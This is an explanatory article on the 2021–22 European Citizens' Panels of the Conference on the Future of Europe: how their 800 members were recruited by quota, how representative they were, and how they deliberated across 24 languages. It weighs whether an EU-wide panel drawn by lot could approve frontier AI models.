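# The European Citizens' Panels of the Conference on the Future of Europe, and whether an EU-wide panel could approve frontier AI

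## What were the European Citizens' Panels, and why are they brought up in debates about AI?

The European Citizens' Panels were four groups of about 200 people each, recruited at random from all 27 European Union countries. They met between September 2021 and February 2022 and adopted 178 recommendations on the Union's future. The panels were part of the Conference on the Future of Europe ("the Conference"), which the European Parliament, the Council and the European Commission ran jointly until May 2022. The Commission has continued to hold citizens' panels since then. The latest, on democratic resilience, discussed artificial intelligence among other subjects. It finished in Brussels on 22 November 2026, when around 150 citizens handed over 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026).

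Some writers on AI governance want ordinary people, chosen by lot, to have a say over the most powerful AI models. Because those models reach every country at once, these writers need evidence that such a group can work across many countries and languages. The European panels are an obvious source.

### Choosing people by lot

Sortition means choosing the members of a public body by lot instead of by election or appointment. Ancient Athens filled most of its magistracies this way, and common-law countries still use it to choose jurors. A citizens' assembly uses sortition to gather a cross-section of the public, gives them time, expert briefings and trained facilitators, and asks them for policy recommendations. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which organisers post invitations to many randomly chosen people and then select the members from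 those who volunteer. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) adopts the political scientist James Fishkin's standard of success, which is that the assembly's decision should come close to what the whole population would decide if everyone could deliberate.

Nearly everyone cites Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018, in which about 100 randomly selected people discussed abortion and other subjects. The assembly made a recommendation on abortion, parliament put the question to a national referendum, and voters changed the constitution. Most modern assemblies likewise only advise politicians or voters, who are free to ignore the advice. A panel that could approve or refuse an AI model would need much more power than that.

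### How the Conference came about

In March 2019 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed a conference on Europe's future. Later that year Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for president of the European Commission, promised to hold it. It was to start in 2020 and run for two years. She also promised to follow up on the results, with legislation where appropriate, and said she was open to changing the EU's treaties.

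The institutions then took more than a year to settle the terms, and the pandemic began during that time. Emmanouilidis and Greubel of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, tabulate the rival positions in *Conference on the Future of Europe (CoFoE) Positions of EU Institutions*. The Parliament adopted its first resolution on 15 January 2020 and the Commission followed a week later, but the Council, which represents the national governments, had no position until 24 June. Before any citizens were recruited, the governments also used that position to place the Conference outside Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union, which covers treaty amendments. If citizens asked for an amendment, it would need a separate procedure afterwards.

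On 10 March 2021 the presidents of the three institutions signed the *Joint Declaration on the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2021). They committed to organising European citizens' panels and to examining "swiftly how to follow up effectively" on the results, each institution within its own powers and in accordance with the treaties. They did not promise to adopt the results. The conference's planned two years had also shrunk to about one, because the signatories wanted conclusions by spring 2022.

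Citizens could take part in the Conference in several ways. A website in the EU's 24 official languages, open from 19 April 2021, collected 17,671 ideas from about 52,000 participants. Several thousand events around the continent drew about 650,000 people. Six countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and the Netherlands) held national citizens' panels. The three institutions organised the four European panels, which had 800 members in total. Twenty-seven polling institutes recruited these members in summer 2021, mainly by random telephone calls.

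These figures, from the Conference on the Future of Europe's *Report on the Final Outcome* (2022), measure different things. An event participant may have attended one evening's talk, while a panel member gave up three weekends. The website's users also chose to take part, and more than a quarter of all contributions came from people who did not disclose where they lived. Recruiting panel members at random was supposed to correct for these problems.

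Each European panel took a cluster of subjects. All four opened in Strasbourg in autumn 2021, met online in November, and finished in a different city:

| Panel | Subjects | First session | Final session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economy, social justice and jobs; education, youth, culture and sport; digital transformation | 17–19 September 2021 | Dublin, 25–27 February 2022 |
| 2 | European democracy; values and rights, rule of law, security | 24–26 September 2021 | Florence, 10–12 December 2021 |
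| 3 | Climate change and environment; health | 1–3 October 2021 | Warsaw and Natolin, 7–9 January 2022 |
| 4 | The EU in the world; migration | 15–17 October 2021 | Maastricht, 11–13 February 2022 |

Panel 1 covered digital technology, along with jobs, schools and sport. Its members made "an ethical and safe digital transformation" one of their five headings.

The recommendations then went to the Conference Plenary, an assembly of members of the European Parliament, national ministers and parliamentarians, commissioners, local politicians, trade unions, employers, civil society groups and citizens. Each panel sent 20 members, drawn by lot from those who volunteered, and these 80 ambassadors defended the panels' texts in the Plenary. Over seven meetings, the Plenary combined the recommendations with material from the national panels and the website into 49 proposals, which the three presidents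 received on 9 May 2022.

The panels resembled the earlier European Citizens' Consultations of 2006–2007, in which more than 1,800 randomly selected people in 27 countries debated the Union's future. A group of foundations and think tanks organised the consultations, with part of the money coming from the Commission. Most of the debate took place in separate national meetings, and 27 delegates combined the results at the end, whereas the 2021 panels put people from different countries into the same small groups.

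### Who can do what in the EU

The Plenary's proposals went to three institutions with different powers. According to the European Parliament's *What do the EU institutions do?*, the Commission, with one commissioner from each country, proposes laws and checks that countries apply them. The Parliament (720 members, directly elected every five years) and the Council (one minister from each government) then negotiate and adopt those laws, usually together. The European Council is separate from the Council. It consists of the heads of state or government, who meet at least four times a year to set the Union's general direction.

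The Union can act only in fields where the treaties allow it to, which are called competences. The European Commission sorts them into three main kinds. In a few fields, such as the customs union and competition rules for the single market, only the Union can legislate. In a longer list, which includes the single market, consumer protection, energy and the environment, both the Union and its member countries can legislate, but a country may do so only where the Union has not. In the remaining fields, among them education, culture and industry, the Union can support what countries do but cannot pass laws of its own. AI is not on any of these lists. The AI Act, the Union's main law on the technology, is based chiefly on its power to legislate for the single market.

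A proposal that goes beyond the existing competences therefore requires treaty change. A government, the Parliament or the Commission submits an amendment to the Council, which passes it to the European Council. If the leaders decide to examine it, they normally call a convention of national parliamentarians, leaders, members of the European Parliament and the Commission, which has to reach a recommendation by consensus. A conference of governments must then agree the text, also by consensus. Every member state then has to ratify it, which in Ireland would almost certainly mean a referendum, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. According to EUR-Lex's *Revision of EU treaties*, governments cannot use the simplified revision procedures to extend the Union's powers.

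The European Council, which decides whether a proposed treaty amendment is considered, was not one of the three institutions that signed the Joint Declaration. The citizens' most ambitious ideas therefore depended on a body that had made no commitment to them, although the same governments sit, through their ministers, in the Council of the EU, which had signed.

### What "approving frontier AI" would mean

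Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising case law, whereas older systems did one. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary next year, so any body that had to approve frontier models would regularly have new ones to consider.

Approval means permission that a developer needs before going ahead. It could be required at three points, and a panel's task would differ at each.

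A developer might need approval to train a model, which means running the long and expensive computation that produces it. There would be no model to test yet, so a panel would have to decide based on a plan, some forecasts of what the finished model could do, and the developer's account of its precautions.

Approval of internal use comes later, when the model exists and the company wants to use it on its own code or research. Evaluators can examine the model by then, but the public sees little or nothing of what happens.

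A model is released when outsiders get access to it, either through a service the company controls or through published weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company can withdraw a service, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Weights can also become public without the company deciding to publish them. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) describe in *Democratising AI* how Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to approved applicants, but the weights leaked a week later.

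At all three points, somebody has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and there is no agreed answer. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, governments set out to define when the risks from the "design, development, deployment, and use" of frontier models would be severe. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that no authoritative and universally accepted thresholds have appeared since. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also treats the criteria for accepting risk as unsettled, and lists affected members of the public among those who should help settle them, along with developers, standards bodies and researchers.

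How likely a model is to help someone build a weapon is a technical question, but whether that risk is worth accepting for the model's benefits is a question of values. Expertise in machine learning gives no special authority over the second question, so citizens can have a say in it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes roughly this distinction. According to the post, assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, while specialists should diagnose technical incidents because that requires speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy. Approving a particular model requires both a technical finding and a value judgement, usually under time pressure.

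### Why a bloc of countries looks like a middle level

The argument for a regional panel is that the risks of AI cross borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that data flows, shared infrastructure and supply chains expose even well-governed states to failures elsewhere. A Danish panel could give a considered view of which risks Danes will accept, but it would have no standing to accept them for neighbouring countries. Seger and colleagues similarly argue that existing democratic processes work only for decisions whose effects stay within the borders of democratic societies. For decisions with cross-border effects, they propose consulting a group drawn by lot from "the population of an impacted region, or even the global population".

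In principle, a global panel has a better claim than an EU one because everybody lives with the risk, but it has no one to enforce its decisions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that countries disagree about what the risks are, have conflicting standards, and lack a standard procedure for enforcing the law together across borders. In 2021, a worldwide citizens' assembly called the Global Assembly brought together 100 people chosen by lot to discuss climate change around the UN summit in Glasgow, but no government had to follow its recommendations.

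The EU seems to sit between the two. It covers 27 countries, can pass laws that bind companies in all of them, and has already run panels drawn by lot from its whole population. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) call the Conference "a good precedent" for AI, though they credit it to the Commission alone. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was then Taiwan's digital minister. The three writers imagine a global assembly that would agree on the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights, while more local assemblies worked out policies for their own political settings.

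Landemore returned to the plan in August 2026, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. By then she was worried about time, so she would now start with a mass consultation through the AI companies' own chatbots, which she considers the only method fast enough. Online deliberation between people would come next, followed by citizens' assemblies in every country and region, which would feed into a global assembly that the UN would convene. The resulting text would bind governments only through reputation, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, with no court to enforce it.

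Antoine Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* comes closer to the idea of approval. Vergne proposes standing juries, drawn by lot, to oversee artificial general intelligence, including one for "Safety Review". As proof, he cites the ten European panels held by the time he wrote, which had around 2,000 members in total. He does not specify what the safety jury could forbid. The panels are good evidence that Europeans can deliberate together, but much weaker evidence that such a group could rule on a technical case against a deadline, because none of the ten had to do so.

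Neither Landemore nor Vergne asks for an EU panel with the power to license individual models, and geography alone weakens the case for one. The risks cross the EU's borders just as they cross Denmark's, and most of the developers are outside the EU. Landemore quotes a forecast essay, "Europe 2031", in which the region has 5 per cent of the world's computing power and one frontier laboratory.

Whether the step is worth taking depends on several things, and a panel could do well on some and badly on others. One is representation, meaning whether the members resemble the population they are drawn from, including the people who refuse when a recruiter phones. Another is the quality of deliberation, meaning whether people without a common language can follow the evidence, argue about it and change their minds. A third is effect, meaning how much of what a panel recommends the EU institutions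 adopt. The panels of 2021–2022 left a substantial record on all three.

There is less evidence on the remaining questions, because no EU panel has ever had the power to approve anything. The legal question is whether the treaties would let the Union give a panel a binding decision. Speed and knowledge are linked, since a panel would have to learn enough about a model to judge it before the model was out of date. On consent, if 200 people chosen by lot accept a risk, it must be clear in what sense the Union's other 450 million inhabitants have accepted it, and what is owed to people outside the Union who would also bear it.

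## How were the 800 people chosen, and whom did they represent?

The Commission hired Kantar, a market research company, to coordinate the 27 national polling agencies that recruited the members. The agencies worked between May and mid-August 2021, according to the Council of the European Union's *Practical modalities of the European Citizens’ Panels* (2021), and also looked for 200 reserve members. Only EU citizens could join, so a Turkish national who had lived in Cologne for thirty years was ineligible. Citizens Take Over Europe, a coalition of campaign groups, objected to the exclusion of non-citizens in an open letter to the Conference Plenary.

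Jones, Migliavacca and colleagues (2022) evaluated the panels for the Commission and had access to Kantar's records. Most of what outsiders know about the recruitment comes from their report, *Study on the Citizens' Panels*.

### From a random telephone number to a seat

In 19 of the 27 countries, interviewers rang randomly generated telephone numbers. Croatia's agency took numbers from a telephone register, and Finland's used a national register. In Ireland and Slovenia, interviewers approached people face to face, and the Dutch and Romanian agencies switched to that method after starting by phone. Luxembourg's agency used an online database of people whom pollsters had previously recruited at random, and Estonia's combined such a database with phone calls. People in these databases have already agreed to a pollster's request once, so they are probably more willing than others to agree again.

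Everyone who answered went through a screening questionnaire. It covered gender, age, education, occupation, region and whether they lived in a town or the countryside, along with practical matters such as diet, disability and comfort with online meetings. It had no questions about politics, the EU or the subjects of the panels.

The interviewer then checked the answers against quotas for six characteristics: country, age, gender, employment, education, and urban or rural residence. Men and women each had half the places within every age group. Some of the other quotas were a long way from the make-up of the population:

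| Characteristic | Share of panel places | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–25 | 33% | about 13% of those aged 16 and over |
| Tertiary degree | 40% | 28% |
| In employment | 40% | 67% |
| Living in a city or town | 72% | 72% |

The organisers wanted young people to have a large say, and they left many places for students, pensioners and the unemployed. They did not try to mirror the EU population, though some of their supporters said the panels did. Daniel Freund, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wrote in his briefing *The Citizens' Assembly for Europe starts on 17.9* (2021) that the members matched the EU population on every criterion. This is wrong for three of the four rows above.

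Each country's share of seats followed degressive proportionality, the European Parliament's rule, under which larger countries get more seats but fewer per inhabitant. Each panel had places for 27 Germans, 22 French, 22 Italians, 17 Spaniards and 15 Poles, and for two people from each of the smallest countries. The minimum was two because every panel needed at least one man and one woman from each member state, according to the Conference's final report. The agencies also tried to recruit people from different regions, and for Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain they looked for at least one person from an overseas territory.

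If places had been proportional to population, France, Germany and Italy would have taken half of them, while Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta would have had less than one member each. Avoiding that made citizens' chances of selection very unequal. Jones and colleagues calculate that a Maltese citizen had 16 chances in a million of being selected, while a German had fewer than 1.5.

### Quota sampling and two-stage selection

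The agencies contacted people at random but filled the places by quota sampling, a non-random method that accepts willing people as they turn up until each category is full. A 60-year-old woman in a Slovak village might have got a place if she answered the phone on Tuesday, but missed out on Thursday because the places for people like her had gone. Nobody could have calculated her chance of selection in advance, because it depended on the order of the calls and on who else said yes. The method also favours people who are easy to reach and quick to agree.

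Two-stage selection, the usual procedure for citizens' assemblies, avoids this. Organisers invite a large random sample, then draw the members by lot, within the quotas, from the pool of people who accept. The Conference had only its reserve list instead of such a pool. Jones and colleagues cite research suggesting that the initial sample tends to be at least 100 times the size of the final group, which for the Conference would have meant inviting at least 80,000 people.

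Software usually makes the second draw, because a simple lottery would reproduce whatever imbalance the pool has. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer, 600 of them graduates, and the panel needs 28 graduates among its 100 members. Each graduate then has a chance of 28 in 600, or 4.7 per cent, and everyone else has a chance of 72 in 400, or 18 per cent. With only one quota there is nothing to decide. With six overlapping quotas, a huge number of different panels would be valid, and the organisers can choose how likely each one is to come up. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, define volunteer $i$'s chance of selection as

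$$\pi_i = \sum_{K \ni i} d_K,$$

where $d_K$ is the probability of drawing panel $K$ and the sum runs over every valid panel that includes $i$. The algorithm searches for the values of $d_K$ that make these chances as equal as the quotas allow.

There are several ways to measure "as equal as". One algorithm, Leximin, raises the lowest chances first. Its weakness is that a volunteer who guesses which rare combination of traits the quotas need can claim to have it and, in the worst case, be certain of a seat. Minimax holds down the highest chance instead, which defeats the trick but often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise, *Goldilocks*, which minimises

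$$\frac{\max(\pi)}{\mathrm{avg}(\pi)} + \gamma \cdot \frac{\mathrm{avg}(\pi)}{\min(\pi)}.$$

The first term grows when someone's chance of being selected is far above average, the second grows when someone's chance is far below average, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. With $\gamma = 1$, the method came close to the best possible result for both terms in most cases when tested on data from real assemblies.

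Lying to recruiters would be a more serious worry for a panel that could keep a company's AI model off the market than for these panels, whose members spent three weekends giving advice. The company, its rivals and its opponents would all have reasons to want someone sympathetic on the panel.

The draw can also be public. Organisers publish an anonymised list of possible panels, usually 1,000, and pick one in a live lottery. A volunteer who appears on 47 of the panels can see that their chance of being chosen is 4.7 per cent. Members of the Conference's panels could not check their chances this way.

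Even a well-selected panel loses members before it meets. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) compared dropout rates across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Dropout was highest among the young, the least educated, racial minorities, indigenous people and those without settled housing. The paper's method uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's probability of dropping out, then simulates many possible sets of dropouts. It chooses the alternates who would, on average, bring the panel closest to its quotas again. In tests on real data, it gave better representation than the usual rules of thumb and needed fewer alternates. Kantar followed one of those rules of thumb by giving its reserve list the same overall profile as the panels, although the people who drop out generally have a different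 profile.

### Who turned up

None of the four panels reached 200 members at any session:

| Members attending | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 173 | 179 | 177 |
| Panel 2 | 176 | 167 | 159 |
| Panel 3 | 168 | 173 | 165 |
| Panel 4 | 187 | 183 | 174 |
| All four (target: 800) | 704 | 702 | 675 |

Jones and colleagues call this a shortfall of around 10 per cent, but by their own counts it was 12 per cent at the first session and 16 per cent at the last. Some turnover doesn't show in the totals, because Kantar recruited replacements between sessions.

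The missing members came disproportionately from a few countries. At the first session, Panel 3 had only about a third of its target of 15 Poles. Czech attendance was between a third and a half of its target in three panels and 80 per cent in the fourth. Kantar recruited again in Poland, Czechia, Bulgaria, Luxembourg and Portugal. At the final session, every panel still had fewer than ten Poles, including Panel 3, which held that session in Warsaw.

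The share of contacted people who agreed to take part ranged from 0.7 to 30 per cent across countries, with a median of 5 per cent. In six countries it was 1 per cent or less. Kantar blamed the low rates mainly on low trust. Malta and Ireland had by far the highest rates. Ireland's interviewers met people in person while Malta's phoned them, so the method of contact cannot fully explain the differences between countries.

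Greubel and Stratulat (2021) talked to members at the first panel's opening weekend and report in *Una casa para todos* that quite a few had thought the phone call offering a free trip to Strasbourg was a sales pitch or a joke. Many had never heard of the Conference, and several had agreed only after checking online that it existed. The journey put off others, especially people who lived far from an airport or had never been abroad. One Maltese member needed more than 15 hours to get there.

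Graduates were the easiest group to recruit and made up 57 per cent of Panel 4, against 28 per cent of the EU population. Across all the panels, they were 44 per cent of the people selected by mid-August, according to Freund's briefing, and about half of those who took part, according to Jones and colleagues. That rise is consistent with less educated recruits dropping out more often, as they did in the North American assemblies. Kantar's agencies had trouble finding people with only primary schooling, who tend to be old and were less interested in an EU event. The large quota for under-26s made this harder, because hardly any young Europeans left school that early.

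Gunnar Beck, a member of the European Parliament from the nationalist Identity and Democracy group, complained to the Commission about this. He argued that the Conference lacked people from migrant backgrounds, people on ordinary incomes, and workers such as farmers and labourers (Beck, 2022, *Lack of diversity among the citizens selected to participate*). He was right about education, but his other claims cannot be checked. The employment quota distinguished only between people with and without a job, so it could not produce a mix of occupations, and the recruiters did not ask about ethnic origin, religion or income. The evaluators could not collect most of the missing data because the Commission had asked them to remove sensitive questions from their surveys. They did ask about personal finances, but too few members answered.

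### What the members thought of the EU

The evaluators could ask about politics, and they compared the members' answers with Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, and with turnout at the last European election:

| | Panel members surveyed | EU population |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image of the EU | 67% | 45% |
| Totally agree that more decisions should be taken at EU level | 44% | about 20% |
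| Disagree with that | 12% | 34% |
| Voted in the 2019 European election | 77% | about 50% |

For 37 per cent of the members surveyed, the panel was their first involvement in any civic activity or association. But as a group, members were much more favourable to the EU than the public they were making recommendations for.

Only 61 per cent of the members answered the survey behind these figures, and keen members may have been the most likely to answer. The survey also went out after the first session, when members had already spent a weekend as guests of the European Parliament. In a later survey, 75 per cent said that taking part had improved their image of the EU, so the panels themselves may have caused some of the gap in the first two or three rows.

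Turnout is the best evidence of the four, however, because attending a panel could not change whether someone had voted in 2019. Even if the members who did not answer the survey had voted at the same rate as the general public, turnout across the panels would have been about 66 per cent. The members' age and education are unlikely to account for the difference, although Jones and colleagues suggest that they could. By their own figures, turnout was 59 per cent among Europeans who had studied to the age of 20 or beyond, so even a panel consisting entirely of such people would have fallen well short of 77 per cent. The panels also included many people under 26, who vote less, and some of whom were too young to vote in 2019. Some members may have misremembered or exaggerated, but most of the gap probably arose because voters were more likely to agree to take part.

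In a written question published by the European Parliament (2022), critics had already asked the Council how a selection that ignored political affiliation could guarantee pluralism, given that projects of this kind usually suffer from self-selection.

### The same gap on a panel about AI

One could guess which way a panel on the future of Europe would be biased, since people who like the EU are more willing to give up weekends for it. The bias of a panel on AI is harder to guess. An invitation to judge AI models might appeal most to people who use them all day, or to people who are afraid of losing their jobs to them, and the mix could differ from country to country. The organisers would not find out unless someone set a quota for attitudes to technology.

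The European Commission's present method would not set a quota on opinion. Its guide to the newer panels of about 150 people, *People-powered Politics*, lists geography, gender, age, education and socioeconomic background as the criteria. Elsewhere, quotas on opinion are fairly common. The Scottish Citizens' Assembly of 2019–20 took account of volunteers' views on independence and EU membership and of how they voted. Assos and colleagues give the example of a 100-member panel in Wisconsin, where 42 per cent of people are Democrats, 42 per cent Republicans and 16 per cent neither. Its quotas might be 40 to 44 members from each party and 12 to 20 undecided voters. Jones and colleagues recommend that future European panels also select for attitudes to the subject under discussion.

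To balance a panel by opinions about AI, the organisers would need a question to which they already knew the public's answer in all 27 countries. They would need to poll the public again often, because opinions about a new technology can change quickly. The choice of question would also matter, because a panel balanced on whether AI does more good than harm could still be lopsided on whether governments should slow it down. People could also invent an opinion to fit an unfilled category, and an interviewer could not check it the way they can check an age against an identity card.

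### How much 200 people can reveal about 450 million

Over-representing the young has a statistical price, though a modest one. According to Jones and colleagues, a person aged 16 to 25 had 3.7 times the chance of selection of someone aged 26 to 54, and 3.2 times that of someone aged 55 or over. To estimate what the whole population thinks, an analyst has to reverse this by counting each young member's answer once, each middle-aged member's 3.7 times and each older member's 3.2 times. The estimate then leans heavily on some members, and so on the luck of who they happen to be. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish converts this loss into an effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

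$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of member $i$. With a third of the 200 members in each age group, the average weight is (1 + 3.7 + 3.2) / 3 = 2.633, and the average squared weight is (1 + 13.69 + 10.24) / 3 = 8.31. The effective sample size is therefore 200 × 2.633² / 8.31, or about 167.

For an evenly divided question at 95 per cent confidence, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 167), or 7.6 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for 200 equally weighted people. Correcting for the country seats as well, using national populations in 2021, lowers the effective number of people to roughly 150 and raises the margin to 8 points. The places reserved for young people and small countries therefore widen the margin by about one point. That seems a small loss of precision for including people from Malta and Latvia, particularly if the aim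 is to hear a wide range of experience and not to run a poll.

These calculations assume that the people asked to take part agreed, but in the typical country about 95 per cent did not.

Suppose that EU citizens are evenly split over whether to take a certain risk from AI, and that 6 per cent of supporters accept the recruiter's invitation but only 4 per cent of opponents do. For every 1,000 people contacted, 30 supporters and 20 opponents join, so the panel starts out divided 60 to 40. A two-point difference in acceptance rates has moved the result by ten points, which is more than the margin of error. Increasing the panel to 2,000 members would shrink that margin to 2.5 points, but the panel would still be split 60 to 40. Quotas for age or education would help only to the extent that supporters and opponents differed in age or education.

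Small differences in acceptance rates skew a panel more when few people accept. If 31 per cent of supporters and 29 per cent of opponents had said yes, the same two-point difference would have produced a panel split 52 to 48.

In this example supporters are one and a half times as willing to join as opponents. The turnout figures imply a bigger difference among the real members. People who had voted in 2019 were about three times as likely as non-voters to end up on a panel, or twice as likely if the members who skipped the survey voted at the general rate. The panels adopted a recommendation only if 70 per cent of the votes cast were in favour, and chance would almost never produce a majority of that size from an evenly divided public. Refusals could produce one before any debate if supporters were 2.3 times as willing to join as opponents. Voting and joining a panel are similar acts, so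 the gap between people with different views on AI would probably be narrower than the gap between voters and non-voters. Nobody could measure it from a selection like Kantar's, which recorded no attitudes.

Two-stage selection would let organisers see the problem, because they could survey the whole pool before the draw and compare it with the public, but it would not make anyone more willing to take part. Raising the acceptance rate would help more. Jones and colleagues suggest posting letters, which look more trustworthy than a phone call and reach people without a phone contract, and publicising the panel beforehand so that the invitation is not a complete surprise. They also want recruiters to explain from the first contact what practical support is available, since two weekends away from home and a third online are hard for anyone who looks after children or relatives. They cite a Canadian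 assembly that recruited by letter and had acceptance rates of between 10 and 38 per cent, depending on age and gender, which is much better than in most of Europe in 2021.

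## How did the panels deliberate in 24 languages, and how well?

Panel 1, whose subjects included digital technology, first met in the European Parliament in Strasbourg in September 2021. Its 173 members listened to opening speeches, got used to their headsets and then split into 15 subgroups, where they did most of their talking over three weekends. The other three panels followed the same plan.

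### From a blank page to 48 recommendations

The panel spent its first weekend choosing topics. According to the European Policy Centre (EPC), facilitators began by asking the subgroups two questions, "What matters most in your life in general?" and "What does the EU mean to you?" Members described the Europe they would like to see and drew subjects for debate from those descriptions. By Sunday the panel had agreed on five "streams": employment, the future economy, social justice, education and digital technology. The organisers then gave each stream to three subgroups and assigned members to streams regardless of what they had wanted to discuss.

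The second weekend, in November, took place online, with the main moderators in a Brussels studio. Experts briefed each stream. The subgroups then identified problems to solve, called "issues", and answered them with "orientations", first outlines of what should change and why. Panel 1 produced 142 groups of orientations.

The pandemic delayed the third weekend until February 2022, when the panel met at Dublin Castle and some members joined by video. In an "open forum", members read all the orientations and each chose up to ten per stream as priorities. They then went back to their November subgroups, which turned the most popular orientations into recommendations. Each subgroup usually wrote between one and three, and never more than five. Each recommendation had to state the change members wanted, justify it and list the orientations it was based on. Subgroups commented on each other's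 drafts, and on Sunday the whole panel voted, adopting 48 recommendations.

The Conference on the Future of Europe's final report says each subgroup had 12 to 14 people, while Jones and colleagues say 8 to 12. The lower range fits the attendance better, since 177 people in 15 subgroups is just under 12 each. So about a dozen people drafted each recommendation that some 170 voted on. A typical member of Panel 1 had helped write about three of the 48 adopted recommendations and had mostly not heard the subgroup discussions behind the other 45.

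### How the vote worked

Before the vote, every member received all the drafts, machine-translated from English. A moderator read each draft aloud in English while interpreters translated it into the other languages, and members voted for or against it, or abstained, on an online form. Two members who had volunteered sat on the committee that supervised the count.

A recommendation passed if at least 70 per cent of the votes cast were in favour, and abstentions did not count as votes. This let members who felt unable to judge a text stay out of the decision, but a recommendation could also pass without the support of most members. If 50 of 170 members abstained, for example, it would need 70 per cent of 120 votes, or 84, which is slightly less than half of the panel.

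All three recommendations concerning minorities that reached the vote in the four panels fell short of the threshold. But a high threshold works best when the voters know the subject, and the panellists were mostly judging other people's work at the end of a long weekend.

### Four or five languages to a room

Interpreting directly between all 24 official EU languages would take 24 × 23 = 552 combinations, so the European Parliament's interpreters relay some speeches through a "pivot" language. A speech in Estonian might go into English first and from English into Portuguese. This worked for the plenary meetings, where one person spoke at a time. The organisers limited each subgroup to four or five languages, which means 20 combinations at most. Participants' languages therefore partly determined who could debate with whom, although Jones and colleagues did not notice any topic on which this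 caused a significant problem.

On 16 November, after two of the four panels had met online, the European Commission's *Europeans meet up online to discuss the Future of Europe* (2021) said in its headline that debate in 24 languages worked. This was largely true of spoken debate. Most members told the evaluators that they had no difficulty using their preferred language, and the languages with the most speakers in the room got the most speaking time.

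Interpretation changed how people talked. They made statements more often than they answered each other, because everyone had to wait for the interpreters to finish. When several people in a row spoke the same language, they tended to forget to wait, and someone had to remind them.

A researcher from France's national research centre, the CNRS, observed five subgroups of Panel 2 and its plenary meetings. The resulting peer-reviewed article, *Using the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2025), reports that members had to stay seated at a microphone and keep to their own language. Moderators asked German speakers who had switched to English to switch back. The interpreters' even tone also removed much of the anger or irony from what people said. The researcher suggests that this may have helped quieter members, because forceful speakers lose some of their advantage when everyone hears the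 same calm voice, and calls the effect "equalization in boredom". The idea is plausible, but a single observer who understood four of the languages could not establish how often this happened.

People who spoke only one language struggled whenever the interpretation equipment failed. In one subgroup, a 77-year-old Hungarian was isolated because he could not get the interpretation to work. Meals and coffee breaks had no interpreters, so most members spent them with people who spoke their language, while those who spoke several languages moved between groups.

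Recording ideas in writing caused more trouble than discussing them. Each facilitator typed the subgroup's ideas into a spreadsheet, and Google Translate filled in columns for the other languages. In a subgroup with a Romanian facilitator, an interpreter put a French member's idea into Romanian, possibly by way of English. The facilitator typed a version of it, and the software translated that back into French. The CNRS researcher saw a French speaker's "égalité" (equality) come back as "émancipation".

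Jones and colleagues report similar cases. One member objected that "curriculum" had become "qualification". Another complained that the Finnish version of a finished recommendation was "horrible", and the facilitator invited the subgroup to concentrate on the English text before agreeing to it. Arguments about wording took time away from discussion of the substance. They also favoured members who could read English or the facilitator's language, because only they could check the text. More educated people tend to have better English, so this probably strengthened the position of graduates, who were already over-represented.

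Translation software has improved since then. DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on citizens' assemblies, praises later EU panels for using AI to draft recommendations in several languages at once.

### What the experts contributed

Experts gave talks and answered questions at the first two weekends. In the online stream meetings, they took up 61 per cent of the speaking time. At the third weekend they gave no talks, and subgroups instead sent questions to a "knowledge and information corner", where experts and fact-checkers wrote short answers. The Common Secretariat, made up of staff from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, checked each answer for accuracy, clarity and neutrality before the subgroup saw it.

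The organisers wanted to stop individual experts from steering the final texts, but the arrangement also let officials of the three institutions vet the facts behind recommendations addressed to those institutions. Jones and colleagues describe no abuse of this and judge that the fact-checking worked well.

Outside observers were less satisfied with the experts. A High-Level Advisory Group, co-chaired by the former European Council president Herman Van Rompuy and the political scientist Brigid Laffan, published its assessment three days before Panel 1's final weekend. In Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Conference on the Future of Europe* (2022), the group describes ten-minute talks in which some experts promoted their own views or used jargon that members could not follow. It partly blames the organisers for not briefing the experts properly, and calls the contribution of experts and fact-checkers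 marginal.

The evaluators' observations mostly support that last point. Members referred to an expert's contribution in only 3 of the 12 observed subgroups, and in 11 they relied mainly on other kinds of argument, such as personal experience. In 8 subgroups, they looked for facts to support their recommendations. All 12 used the fact-checkers at least once, but only 4 did so regularly. Still, more than 70 per cent of members surveyed were satisfied with the experts' talks at the online weekend, and members may have learned from the talks without mentioning them.

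Members also received summaries of what the public had posted on the Conference's website. According to the Conference's final report, many of those ideas were included in the recommendations, but the evaluators heard the website mentioned in only 7 of the 40 subgroup weekends they observed.

The most avoidable gap was in basic information about the EU. The material sent to members before the meetings did not explain the EU's powers, institutions or main policies, because the organisers did not want to limit what people could suggest. As a result, some members recommended things the EU was already doing, or that would have required large changes to its powers.

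### Who spoke and who was heard

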